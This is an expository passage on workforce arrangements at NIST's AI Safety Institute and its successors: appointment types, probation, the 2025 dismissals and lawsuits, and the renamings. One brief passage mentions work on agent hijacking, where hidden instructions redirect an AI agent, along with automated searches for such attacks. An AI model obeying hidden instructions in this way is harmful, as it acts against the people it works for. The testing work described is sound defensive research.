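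NIST's staff pages are more useful for the present than for 2024. They show that a research scientist at CAISI, the institute's successor, is a federal employee (NIST's *Jodi Casabianca* (2026)). But the "(Fed)" label does not show whether an employee is permanent, on a term appointment, or in a probationary period. The contractor label also does not mean that someone will leave soon. Chloe Autio, a contractor in Tabassi's office in 2024, was still a contractor at NIST in 2026, according to NIST's *AI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division Staff*.

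The institute may have had guest researchers whose names never became public. Later, in December 2025, NIST listed guest researcher arrangements alongside federal hiring as a way for AI experts to work at CAISI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

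## New employees: term appointments and probation

The institute also hired its own staff, whom NIST employed and paid. Some held term appointments, which end on a set date. New employees, even those in permanent jobs, had little protection against dismissal while on probation. In February 2025, NIST staff expected an order to dismiss everyone on probation, which would cover new permanent employees but not professors on loan.

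### The federal hiring drive

Biden's October 2023 executive order started a "National AI Talent Surge" across the government. According to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's report to the president, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), agencies hired more than 150 people for AI and related jobs in the five months after the order. Another 22 came through special technology programs, such as the Presidential Innovation Fellows. By November 12, 2024, the total was over 250, according to OPM (2024).

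The plan for the following year was twice as large. Agencies told the task force that they would hire more than 500 people between September 2024 and September 2025, and that they needed another 350. The task force listed the 500 separately from the people agencies had already hired, and Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, also took it as a plan for new hires. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* instead treats 500 as the goal for the whole hiring drive. The figure excludes the Defense Department, which had much bigger plans.

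The institute had about a dozen staff in October 2024, or 5% of the 250, and some of them were on loan.

### Direct hire

OPM gave all agencies two shortcuts for carrying out Biden's order. One was direct-hire authority for AI jobs, which lets an agency hire any qualified applicant without rating and ranking the others. By April 2024 agencies had used direct hire in about 30% of their AI job notices. The other shortcut let agencies appoint temporary staff for up to four years in the excepted service, the part of the civil service outside the ordinary competitive hiring rules.

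The institute's known job notices all cite direct hire. Under direct hire, NIST still had to advertise, but every applicant who met the minimum qualifications went straight to the hiring manager, and veterans did not get their usual preference. The institute took applications for about a week at a time. New employees had to pass the government's suitability checks, and technical staff also had to take a drug test.

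NIST hardly needed OPM's help to fill technical jobs. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012), an August notice, gave it permanent direct-hire authority for most scientific and engineering posts in the third of its five pay bands and above. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2019) added information technology, so the authority covered the institute's model testers, whose jobs were advertised as IT specialist posts. The authority did not cover administrative jobs, so when the institute advertised for a policy analyst, it probably relied on OPM's authority, which included management and program analysts.

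Direct hire is a way to recruit people for permanent posts or posts with an end date. It does not exempt anyone from probation.

### Pay bands

Most federal office workers are on a pay scale with 15 grades. NIST began testing its own system in 1987 and made it permanent ten years later. The system sorts jobs into four career paths, including a scientific and an administrative one, and divides each into five broad pay bands. Managers can offer some recruits a higher starting salary, and raises depend on performance ratings. An OPM evaluation of the system's first years found that NIST kept more of its top performers than a comparison group did.

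NIST's personnel system made it easier to offer a good salary, and a manager at the institute could hire an engineer near the top of the pay range. But the system did not raise the maximum. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2024), a pay chart for the Washington area, lists a top rate of $191,900, the same as on the ordinary federal scale.

### What the institute advertised

Three notices from the last months of the Biden administration show that the institute offered different terms for different jobs. NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024), open from October 30 to November 6, 2024, advertised for an analyst to write briefing papers and speeches for the director and help manage projects. The job was permanent and paid $99,200 to $153,354, but "a probationary period may be required."

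A week later the institute was looking for someone to test AI models and try to get around their safeguards. The job paid up to $191,900, and the person could live anywhere in the country. A commercial jobs site that carried a copy of NIST's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) listed the post as permanent, but according to the text, the appointment "may be extended up to four years without further competition," which a permanent job would not need. An applicant could not have told whether the listing was wrong or NIST had pasted in a sentence from another notice.

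The institute advertised for a supervisor of this work from January 16 to 22, 2025. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025) repeats the sentence about four years, but this time the site listed the job as temporary. It was almost certainly a term appointment, because NIST limits what it calls temporary appointments to 24 months. The duties included checking that AI systems complied with Biden's executive order, which Trump repealed two days before applications closed.

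These notices show that the institute was willing to hire even the people who would lead its testing for limited terms, but they are too few to show what share of its employees were on such terms.

### Two separate limits

According to NIST's guide to its appointment types, term appointments suit jobs that will last more than one year but less than four. The guide lists project work and uncertain funding among the reasons to use them, and the institute's funding was uncertain.

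Probation lets an agency see how a new employee performs before dismissal becomes difficult. A new employee on a three-year term has both a probationary period and an end date. After the first year, usually only the end date remains. A new permanent employee is on probation but has no end date, and a permanent employee with ten years' service normally has neither.

Even specialists blur the terms. Graduate School USA's *The Probationary Period*, a guide for federal workers, contrasts "probationary" employees with "permanent" ones, although most people on probation hold permanent jobs. Probation can also be confused with the three years that a permanent employee must usually serve before moving from "career-conditional" to "career" status. Career status improves an employee's position in a layoff and right to return to government later, but protection against individual dismissal normally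 comes earlier, at the end of probation.

Under the U.S. Code, an agency that wants to remove a protected employee for misconduct must normally give 30 days' written notice with its reasons, let the employee reply, and issue a written decision. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that can order reinstatement. An employee on probation usually gets only a written explanation and a termination date. Before 2025, federal regulations let probationary employees appeal to the board only on narrow grounds, mainly that the agency had acted for partisan political reasons or because of their marital status.

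### When a term runs out

A term job "ends automatically" on its expiry date unless the agency has removed the employee sooner, according to the eCFR. The law does not treat the expiry as a dismissal because the employee accepted the end date when taking the job. The agency does not have to show that the employee did anything wrong, and the employee normally cannot appeal.

In practice, a manager who wants an employee gone, or a new administration that wants a smaller office, may only have to let appointments expire without renewing them. Term employees also do not gain "competitive status," which lets career employees apply for many permanent federal jobs without competing against the general public. A tester with four years of excellent work therefore has no claim to a permanent post.

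A term employee is fairly secure between the end of the first year and the date the appointment expires, because NIST generally has to follow the same procedure to remove them as it would for a permanent employee. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 layoff handbook also covers term employees, including those in NIST's pay system.

The Code of Federal Regulations then in force called a term employee's first year a "trial period." The agency could end the job at any time during that year, with the same limited procedures as for probation.

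### How long probation lasted

The rules below are those that applied before Trump changed them in April 2025.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) set probation at one year for most permanent jobs in the competitive service and did not let agencies extend it. Earlier federal work counted toward the year if it was for the same agency and in the same line of work, with no more than one break of up to 30 days. Someone who moved to the institute from a similar job elsewhere in the Commerce Department could therefore get credit for that work, but a White House aide who took a new appointment at NIST generally could not.

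Most employees in the excepted service had to wait longer for full appeal rights. The U.S. Code required two years of continuous service in the same or similar jobs, unless they had finished a trial period in a job that could become permanent. Veterans with hiring preference needed only one year. This is probably why Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* described probationary employees as typically in their "first year or two" on the job.

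Since 1987, NIST had been able to keep its scientists and engineers on probation for up to three years, on the grounds that a year is often too short to judge research. Two federal appeals court decisions then weakened the rule. One of them, in a 2002 case about an Air Force employee, held that someone with a year of continuous service could have appeal rights even while still on probation. As a result, NIST's three-year probation might protect it from appeals only during the first year.

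NIST restored the longer period in June 2012. *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012) waived the parts of the U.S. Code on which the court had relied, under NIST's special legal authority over personnel. It also waived the regulation that gave employees on probation their narrow right of appeal. A NIST physicist in her third year could therefore have less protection than an accountant in his second year, though laws against discrimination and retaliation still covered both.

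The institute put its testers in NIST's scientific career path, where a permanent employee who had joined as far back as February 2022 could still have been on probation in February 2025. Fortune reported that month that probation typically lasted one year, which was right for the government as a whole but not for these scientists. Because the institute was only 15 months old, all the permanent technical staff it had recruited from outside government might still have been on probation. The policy staff who arrived in its first few months would have finished theirs.

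It is unclear how long probation lasted for scientists on term appointments. NIST did not list the general rule giving term employees a one-year trial period among the regulations it waived. These scientists may therefore have gained protection after one year, while permanent colleagues doing the same work waited up to three.

### Promotions and transfers

A promotion did not normally put a protected employee back on probation. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Probationary period; when required*, someone who moved or was promoted before finishing probation had to complete the remaining time in the new post. An employee who transferred to NIST after eight months at another agency would ordinarily have had four months left, though in a scientific post NIST's longer period might have applied instead.

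New supervisors were an exception, because they served a separate probation in that role, even if they had worked in government for 20 years. Under the U.S. Code, those who failed it returned to a post of no lower grade and pay than their previous one. Officials carrying out an order to dismiss "all probationary employees" could dismiss new supervisors by mistake if their list did not distinguish between the two kinds of probation.

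An employee's job could also depend on a disputed personnel record. AIP, a physics organization, reported that a union official at the National Science Foundation said managers had illegally reclassified permanent employees as probationary before dismissing them in early 2025. The official said the employees' contracts specified one year of probation.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, was a federal employee. The title of his NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), includes "Fed", the agency's label for its own employees. The page was created the day after Raimondo announced his appointment.

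Whether his job had an end date is not public. VentureBeat, which reported some NIST employees' objections to him in March 2024, described the post as "non-political." An anonymous source told the outlet that officials had rushed him through the hiring process. That account would fit either direct hire or an excepted appointment, and direct hire could have led to a permanent or a term job.

Under almost any plausible appointment, the institute's most prominent technical expert would have been easy to dismiss in February 2025. He had been at NIST for about ten months, and his official biography lists no earlier federal work that could have counted toward probation. He would have been on probation as a permanent employee, or in his trial period as a term employee. In the excepted service, he probably would not have served long enough to have full appeal rights.

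### The six kinds of status

The table compares the main arrangements under the 2024 rules. For IPA assignees, it covers those on detail, the arrangement Reich most likely had.

| Status | Employer | Payer | Maximum length | How it ends | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignee | University or other lender | Lender; NIST may repay it | Two years, plus up to two more | On the agreed date, or earlier if either side withdraws | None over the end of the loan |
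| Detailee | Home agency | Home agency, usually with repayment by NIST | No general limit; the agencies agree on one | On the agreed date, or earlier if an agency ends it | None over an ordinary return; keeps any rights in the home job |
| Guest researcher | Home institution, if any | Home institution or another sponsor | Set in the agreement | On the agreed date; early ending depends on the agreement | None as a federal employee |
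| Term employee | NIST | NIST | Usually four years | Automatically on the end date, or by earlier removal | None at expiry; full rights against earlier removal, usually after the first year |
| Probationary permanent employee | NIST | NIST | No end date; probation lasts one year, or up to three for scientists | Resignation, retirement, layoff or quick dismissal | Very narrow; NIST waived it for scientists |
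| Fully protected employee | NIST | NIST | No end date | Resignation, retirement, layoff or formal removal | Full appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board |

### Six colleagues and one order

Suppose that six people, one from each row of the table, start work at the institute on July 1, 2024, and that on February 20, 2025, the Commerce Department orders NIST to dismiss all its probationary employees. Staff feared something close to this at the time. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on February 19 that everyone on probation at NIST was bracing for dismissal, although the cuts that followed in March were much narrower.

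The first colleague is a computer science professor on an IPA detail. Her university employs her, so she is not on probation at NIST and the order does not apply to her. NIST could still end her assignment by a separate decision, and she would then return to her university.

The second is an analyst on detail from the Department of Energy, where he has worked for six years. He is also safe from the order. If he had joined Energy only in early 2024, he would be on probation there and could lose his job under a similar order to that department while working at NIST.

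The third, a guest researcher, works for a nonprofit that pays her salary, so NIST cannot dismiss her. Her access to the institute depends on her agreement, and the order does not affect it.

The fourth is an engineer whom NIST hired for three years to test models. He expected his job to be secure until July 2027, but he is in the eighth month of his trial period. The order, read literally, might not cover him, because the regulations do not call him probationary. But an official who wanted to dismiss everyone without full protection would include him, and he would have little legal defense.

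The fifth is a policy analyst in a permanent job, her first in government. The order clearly applies to her. She may have left a good job because this one seemed stable, yet she is the easiest of the six to dismiss.

The last colleague moved to the institute after 12 years in another NIST laboratory. He had finished probation long before, and the move did not restart it. NIST could remove him only through the formal procedure or a layoff.

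The order therefore certainly applies to one of the six and probably to a second. NIST hired both from outside, while everyone on loan or visiting keeps their position. Suppose instead that the engineer and the policy analyst had both started in January 2024, and that the engineer's job was also permanent. The analyst would have finished her year of probation a month before the order. The engineer, in the scientific career path, could have had almost two years of probation left.

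## The dismissals of early 2025

In February 2025 news outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people, which would have removed most of the institute's staff. On March 3 the Commerce Department dismissed 73 NIST employees, and there is no evidence that any of them worked at the institute. Others left by choice. The institute lost its director, and NIST's Computer Security Division lost more than a fifth of its federal employees.

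### The director leaves

Elizabeth Kelly announced on LinkedIn that she would step down on Wednesday, February 5, a year after Raimondo named her director (Insurance Journal, 2025). During that year the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Kelly wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). Press reports gave no reason for her departure. She had come from Biden's White House, so she may not have expected to stay long under Trump.

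Reich had left almost three weeks earlier, and Russell may already have left. At least two of the institute's seven leaders had therefore gone before anyone reported planned dismissals.

NIST had also lost its director, Laurie Locascio, who left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards organization. When dismissals were threatened, neither the AI Safety Institute nor NIST had a permanent head to argue for the staff.

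There were other signs that the institute was out of favor. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the institute's staff were not invited to the AI summit in Paris that February. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety."

### Why probationary employees

The most detailed account of the government-wide dismissals is Judge William Alsup's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). On January 20, Trump's first day back in office, OPM's acting director told agencies to list all their probationary employees within four days and decide promptly whether to keep them. By mid-February OPM was telling agencies to dismiss everyone on the lists except the best performers in "mission critical" roles. OPM first set a deadline of February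 13, then moved it to February 17. Agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month.

OPM also supplied a template letter that blamed the employee's performance. Alsup found no mention in the government's records of any performance problem among the people dismissed under the directive. The employees' weak legal protection better explains the dismissals. The AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that they were a natural target for cost-cutting because they were much easier to fire than other staff. He added that they were disproportionately young and working on recent priorities such as AI, so the policy had unintended consequences.

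A new office is especially exposed to such a policy. If an office of 100 people replaces eight of them each year and probation lasts one year, about eight are on probation at any time. In an office that only began hiring a year ago, everyone who came from outside government is on probation.

The reported figures for NIST fit this pattern. If the 497 were all of its probationary employees, they were about 15% of its roughly 3,400 staff. The share was about three-fifths in the CHIPS offices, which run the semiconductor programs that Congress created in 2022. Ball wrote that "virtually all" of the institute's staff were on probation, and Axios wrote that most were, but neither gave a count. Staff on loan were not on probation at NIST.

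Agencies could ask OPM to exempt employees from the dismissals. The National Transportation Safety Board, which was investigating a fatal air collision in Washington, kept all 20 of its probationary employees after its chair wrote to OPM twice. The Justice Department kept all of its probationary employees, more than 10,000 people. It is not public whether the Commerce Department asked for an exemption for NIST.

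### The reports of February 19

The Senate confirmed Howard Lutnick as commerce secretary on February 18. The next day Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and wrote that the cuts meant the institute was "gutted." The 497 included 74 postdocs, 57% of the CHIPS staff working on manufacturing incentives, and 67% of those working on research and development.

Bloomberg Government reported more cautiously that day that NIST might dismiss up to about 500 people. It said that some had received verbal notices but that officials had not settled the final scope, and that institute staff "could also face cuts." The difference in wording mattered because people who had received only verbal notices had not yet been dismissed, and the department could still change its plans.

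Both outlets relied on anonymous sources, and neither NIST nor the department had answered Fortune's request for comment when Fortune published its story the following day. Frazier wrote on February 21 that Trump had "announced plans" to dismiss 497 people at NIST, but there appears to have been no public announcement.

At the start of March, it was still unclear whether the administration would go ahead with the plan, according to AIP's *The Week of March 3, 2025* (2025).

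### What happened on March 3

The Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary NIST employees on March 3, about a seventh of the number reported in February. Axios reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same two totals, also from unnamed sources, and reports dismissals at the National Technical Information Service, another Commerce agency.

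| Group | Reported plan, February 19 | Reported outcome, March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 497 people | 73 people |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of incentives staff and 67% of research staff | 42 people |
| Postdocs | 74 people | None reported |
| AI Safety Institute | "Gutted" | No known dismissals |

The losses in the CHIPS offices are less certain. A dismissed employee quoted by Nextgov said that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had lost their jobs that day. SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025) cites a Reuters report that 60 of the 140 employees in the office handling CHIPS financing had left over the previous week, which is hard to reconcile with the employee's figure. Even if all 42 dismissals were in that office, at least 18 people must have left another way. Axios reported that the department kept some CHIPS employees because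 it was still paying companies.

The department does not seem to have published its own figures. On March 20 the Oregon congressional delegation (2025) asked it to confirm the reports of more than 70 dismissals and to give the number for each office.

### Whether the institute lost anyone

No institute employee has been publicly identified among the 73. If Axios was right that the cuts spared technical staff, any institute employees dismissed would have been policy or administrative staff, not the people who tested AI models. Thirty-one of the 73 worked outside the CHIPS offices, and the reports did not say where, so one or two of them could have been at the institute.

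By March 6, Ball had written that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition." Ball gave no source, but the claim fits Reich's secondhand account, from the following week, that most of the staff had stayed. Both followed the institute closely and would probably have heard about a large cut to such a small staff. Most likely, very few or none of the institute's staff were dismissed.

### Why the list shrank

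The department never publicly explained why it dismissed so many fewer people than planned.

A court ruling may have helped. Unions and other groups sued OPM on February 19, the day the NIST plan became public. On February 27, Judge Alsup held that OPM had probably acted unlawfully in ordering other agencies to dismiss people. His order covered several agencies, such as the Defense Department and the National Park Service, but not NIST. It did not stop the Commerce Department from dismissing staff, but it weakened OPM's pressure to dismiss them all.

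Ball's article mentions that OPM revised its January memo to make clear that it was not ordering dismissals. OPM issued the revision on March 4, the day after the dismissals, so the revision cannot have shortened NIST's list.

Lutnick may have wanted to protect the technical staff. Meyer reported that he had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" at his confirmation hearing and praised its scientists' understanding of AI. House Democrats also wrote to him on February 25 to object to the planned cuts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025). The technology industry's letters came on March 6 and 10, too late to affect the list.

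If no technical staff lost their jobs, then someone had sorted the probationary employees by the kind of work they did. Such sorting, which is roughly what OPM's exception for mission-critical roles allowed, would explain why an institute full of probationary engineers survived. The department was much harsher elsewhere. In late February it dismissed roughly 650 probationary workers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), its weather and ocean agency, according to a senator's spokesman quoted by FedScoop.

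### Reinstated, then dismissed again

Zhang (2025) reported in *Judges Order Immediate Re-hiring of Fired Probationary Employees* that two judges ordered agencies on March 13 to take back dismissed probationary employees. Alsup's order in California applied to six agencies outside the Commerce Department. Judge James Bredar's order in Maryland covered NIST, according to AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025).

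A group of states had brought the Maryland case on March 6, arguing that the government had carried out mass layoffs without giving the states the notice required by law. Bredar issued a temporary restraining order. On April 1 he replaced it with a preliminary injunction requiring 20 agencies to take "all steps necessary" to undo the dismissals, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Mass Firings of Probationary Employees, Maryland v. U.S. Dept of Agriculture* (2025).

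The Commerce Department formally complied with the court order by reinstating the dismissed employees with pay, but it did not let them work. On March 17, its acting general counsel, John Guenther, wrote to them that they had their jobs back but would be on administrative leave, according to Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025). FedScoop saw the version sent to NOAA staff, which described a "paid, non-duty status" for the duration of the lawsuit.

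The reinstatement orders lasted less than a month. On April 8 the Supreme Court suspended Alsup's order, and a day later the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit suspended Bredar's. Both courts relied on standing, the rule that people who sue must have suffered a legal injury of their own. Neither decided whether the dismissals were lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025).

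Guenther then wrote to employees again, in a memo that read, "The Department is reverting your termination action to its original effective date," according to a Reuters report by Douglas and Volcovici. GovExec's *As re-firings begin, judge demands Trump administration tell probationary employees* (2025) reports that a department official confirmed that all Commerce agencies had retroactively dismissed their reinstated employees, about 725 people in total.

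The 73 from NIST were almost certainly part of that total. Adding them to the roughly 650 from NOAA gives about 723, though the total is also approximate.

### The later rulings

On April 18 Alsup accepted that the federal employees' unions, unlike the nonprofits in the case, had standing to sue. He called the claim of poor performance "a total sham" and ordered agencies to tell the dismissed employees that performance was not the reason. But he let new dismissals go ahead if each agency made its own decision. The unions' lawyers argued that backdating the dismissals showed that the Commerce Department had not reconsidered each case and was still following OPM's directive.

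The usual routes for complaints had largely closed. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates unlawful treatment of federal employees, first found the dismissals probably unlawful. Trump then removed its head, and under an acting successor the office dropped thousands of cases on April 21. It said it had no jurisdiction because the dismissals were part of a large-scale effort to shrink the workforce, although the template dismissal letters had cited individual performance. The Merit Systems Protection Board lost its quorum after Trump removed its chair, and it still could not decide cases in September.

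Courts issued major decisions in both lawsuits that month. On September 8 the Fourth Circuit ruled that the states had no standing and told the Maryland court to dismiss their case (Bloomberg Government, *States Lose Bid to Stop Trump Firing Probationary Workers*, 2025). The ruling ended the litigation that had briefly put NIST employees back on the payroll.

Four days later Alsup ruled for the unions. He held that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies' dismissals and had broken the law by doing so. The government argued that OPM had only given guidance and that each agency had used its own judgment. Alsup rejected this, pointing to the deadlines, the daily lists, and the requirement that agencies ask OPM for exemptions.

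Even so, the judge did not order reinstatement. He wrote that the Supreme Court had signaled it would overturn such orders, and that many of the dismissed employees had found other work or no longer had a post to return to. Instead, he told the agencies to correct personnel files and send each person an individual letter by November 14, 2025. He also barred agencies from backdating a second dismissal to the date of the first.

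Alsup's ruling applied to the Commerce Department, according to the National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Court finds OPM unlawfully directed mass firings*. The ban on backdating appeared to cover what the department had done in April. A corrected date could add several weeks to an employee's record of service. But an agency did not have to correct a file if it swore it had assessed the employee individually, and the department has not made public how it handled NIST's 73.

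On September 15 the unions asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to dismiss the government's earlier appeals because the final ruling had made them pointless (AFGE, *Appellees' Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Appeals as Moot*, 2025). As of 2026, no later ruling appears to have returned dismissed NIST employees to their jobs.

### The Computer Security Division

The administration also encouraged employees to leave voluntarily. In late January OPM had emailed federal workers the "Fork in the Road" offer, which let people who resigned take paid leave until September 30. NIST later offered early retirement and payments for leaving. These offers could also apply to employees who were not on probation.

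The Computer Security Division lost about 20 of its 95 federal employees this way, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Its chief, Matthew Scholl, left on April 30. He had joined NIST in 2004, after six years as a technology contractor. Two of the division's group leaders, Tim Hall and David Ferraiolo, left in the same round, as did roughly ten others.

The division works on subjects such as access control, cloud security and cryptography. It also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws. A former NIST official called the departures "massive" and said the remaining staff had already been overworked. Nick Reese, who had worked with the division while at the Department of Homeland Security, expected NIST to produce less research that companies could use.

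The damage was uneven. The cryptography team, which was choosing encryption methods to withstand quantum computers, lost only one person. One source called the team "very solid" and said it could count on many outside collaborators. Scholl's deputy, Jon Boyens, took over as acting chief. But Reese thought the quantum work would need new advocates in the government, because Scholl had done much to win it attention and money.

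These losses, all from one division, amounted to more than a quarter of the number of people dismissed across NIST in March. The agency-wide number who took the offers is not public, and the Oregon delegation asked about that too. There is also no public record of anyone at the institute accepting an offer.

### Critics and defenders

Safety groups responded to the February reports within hours. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe argued that probationary status was the wrong basis for dismissals at the institute. The government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts had recently left the private sector. He said dismissing them would save a trivial amount and leave the country less able to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. He asked the administration to make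 exceptions.

Others appealed to the administration's own goals. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that closing the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China." Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official, told Axios that Lutnick could change the policy but would still need technical, nonpartisan staff to carry it out.

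Ball, a critic of Biden's AI policy, defended the institute. He thought Biden's officials had stretched "AI safety" to cover too much, including bias and misinformation, and had made it divisive. But he saw the institute as focused on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. It had no power to regulate, and it already had agreements to test companies' models. He argued that if the administration closed it, the government would have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere. He wanted its funding increased.

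Hardly anyone defended the NIST cuts specifically. An executive order of February 11 stated the administration's general aim of eliminating "waste, bloat, and insularity." The administration's lawyers also cited December 2023 guidance from Biden's OPM urging supervisors to decide actively whether each new employee should stay. The Office of Special Counsel went further in May 2025, arguing that agencies that had not dismissed many probationary employees were neglecting a way to screen out unsuitable people. The argument has some merit because probation is meant to be a test, but a test requires someone to look at the employee's work, and Alsup found no sign that OPM's directive had involved that.

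Frazier considered another argument supporters might make, that removing risk-averse staff would speed up AI progress. He replied that NIST mainly carried out policies that others had set. His reply is more convincing for NIST as a whole than for the institute, which Biden's administration had created to deal with AI risks. Frazier himself found cuts at the institute less surprising.

### Which predictions held

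The institute kept most of its staff, at least that spring, although Axios had described it as gutted and Fortune had called it "effectively done for." Bloomberg's statement that its employees "could" face cuts was more accurate. Observers had also told Axios that the institute's focus would shift away from safety, and that prediction had more support, since Lutnick removed "safety" from its name in June.

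Frazier's warning of a brain drain is harder to judge. He wrote of the loss of 500 AI experts and compared it with the 205 people who earned AI doctorates in 2022. But many of the 497 worked on semiconductor subsidies, and nobody had reported the postdocs' fields. He also expected states to respond to the loss of federal expertise by passing more AI laws. Later state laws are a poor test of that prediction because it assumed a mass dismissal that did not happen.

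The warning that came closest to what happened was about NIST's work outside the AI Safety Institute. On March 6, the Telecommunications Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to Lutnick that without sustained funding NIST risked losing its top cybersecurity talent. Scholl left eight weeks later, although he was not on probation and had not been dismissed.

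## Two renamings, and hiring again on limited terms

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the fall of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It stayed inside NIST and kept testing models for much the same dangers. Between the two renamings the center recruited again, mostly for jobs with a four-year limit. Those jobs also end after the first year unless the agency certifies in writing that it should keep the employee. By September 30, 2026, none of the center's six teams was hiring.

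### What changed in June 2025

Lutnick presented the first renaming as a break with Biden's policy. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," according to CDO Magazine. The office, however, had no power to regulate anyone. In the same statement, he promised that CAISI would make sure commercial AI systems met national security standards.

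On June 10, a week after the announcement, NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that CAISI would continue to operate within the agency and work with the AI programs in the Information Technology Laboratory. Its slides also listed changes among NIST's leaders. Seven of the eight officials listed had acting titles, including the director, Craig Burkhardt.

CAISSI reports directly to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, but it is unclear whether that arrangement began with the first renaming. Reporting lines were less clear in 2024, when Tabassi was the institute's chief technology officer and also ran an office in the Information Technology Laboratory. Reporting directly to the director removes a layer of management, but it also exposes the center to turnover in NIST's top leadership, and there was a lot of it in 2025.

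The core of the mission changed little. The institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and the center's current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same dangers. Companies still take part voluntarily. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, Commerce's June 2025 list of CAISI's functions began with security guidelines and voluntary agreements with developers, and the current statement still includes both.

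Other parts of the mission changed more. The center now examines foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence, and compares American models with rivals' models. Under Biden, the institute's main international project was a network of government testing bodies. The center's job abroad is now to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." The statement does not mention civil society groups, which were Reich's assignment in 2024.

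FedScoop's judgment that the office's role stayed "more or less the same" is therefore fair for the people who tested models, but less so for anyone doing the jobs Reich and Latonero had held.

The workload also grew. On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 actions and named NIST in over 25 of them. CAISI received 17 assignments, ranging from national security tests to voluntary standards, which was a lot for an office that had employed about a dozen people the previous October. In March 2026, NIST (2026) presented another set of slides to the advisory committee that described five focus areas for the center, including the spread of American AI and competition with China, without using the word "safety" in any of the descriptions.

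### Who stayed

The evidence that the work carried over is stronger than the evidence that the people did. The March 2026 slides list a technical blog post on agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following hidden instructions, as CAISI's work, though it came out in January 2025, when the office was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI also had a system that automatically searched for stronger attacks of this kind. Some of the engineers from the early experiments may have stayed to build it, but a new team could have started from the code the center had published.

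The best evidence about the staff as a whole is still Reich's secondhand account that most of them had stayed, which dates from March 2025, almost three months before the renaming. But a renaming does not end anyone's appointment. An engineer NIST hired in January 2025 would have had the same employer, pay and end date in July. Guest researchers and universities also had their agreements with NIST, and renaming one office would not have cancelled those agreements. Most of the staff of early 2025 therefore probably became CAISI staff, unless they left for other reasons that spring.

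The leadership had changed more. Of the seven leaders of 2024, Kelly and Reich had left before the renaming, and Russell probably had too. By March 2026 Andrew Kane was chief of staff, a post Campbell had held in 2024. Campbell may have stayed, because she was also acting chief operating officer, but NIST named no one at CAISI except Kane in the slides.

### From AI to super intelligence

The second renaming followed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order made "super intelligence," or SI, the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST's careers page, updated the next day, uses the new name throughout. The center therefore very probably became CAISSI on September 29 or 30, about two weeks before Reuters used the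 name.

This change had even less practical effect than the first. The order did not yet change the legal definition of AI, but gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. It exempted existing contracts, according to Stanciuc, so the center probably did not have to renegotiate its agreements with AI companies. NIST told job seekers that the center's 17 assignments from the Action Plan "remain relevant."

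The current mission statement differs in one small way from Commerce's June 2025 version, which named the Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in helping industry develop voluntary standards. The current statement refers only to "NIST staff." The edit may mean nothing, although it fits with the center now reporting to the director rather than a laboratory.

The center was still operating under its new name on November 24, when it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift," the extra ability people gain from using AI (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

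### The call of December 2025

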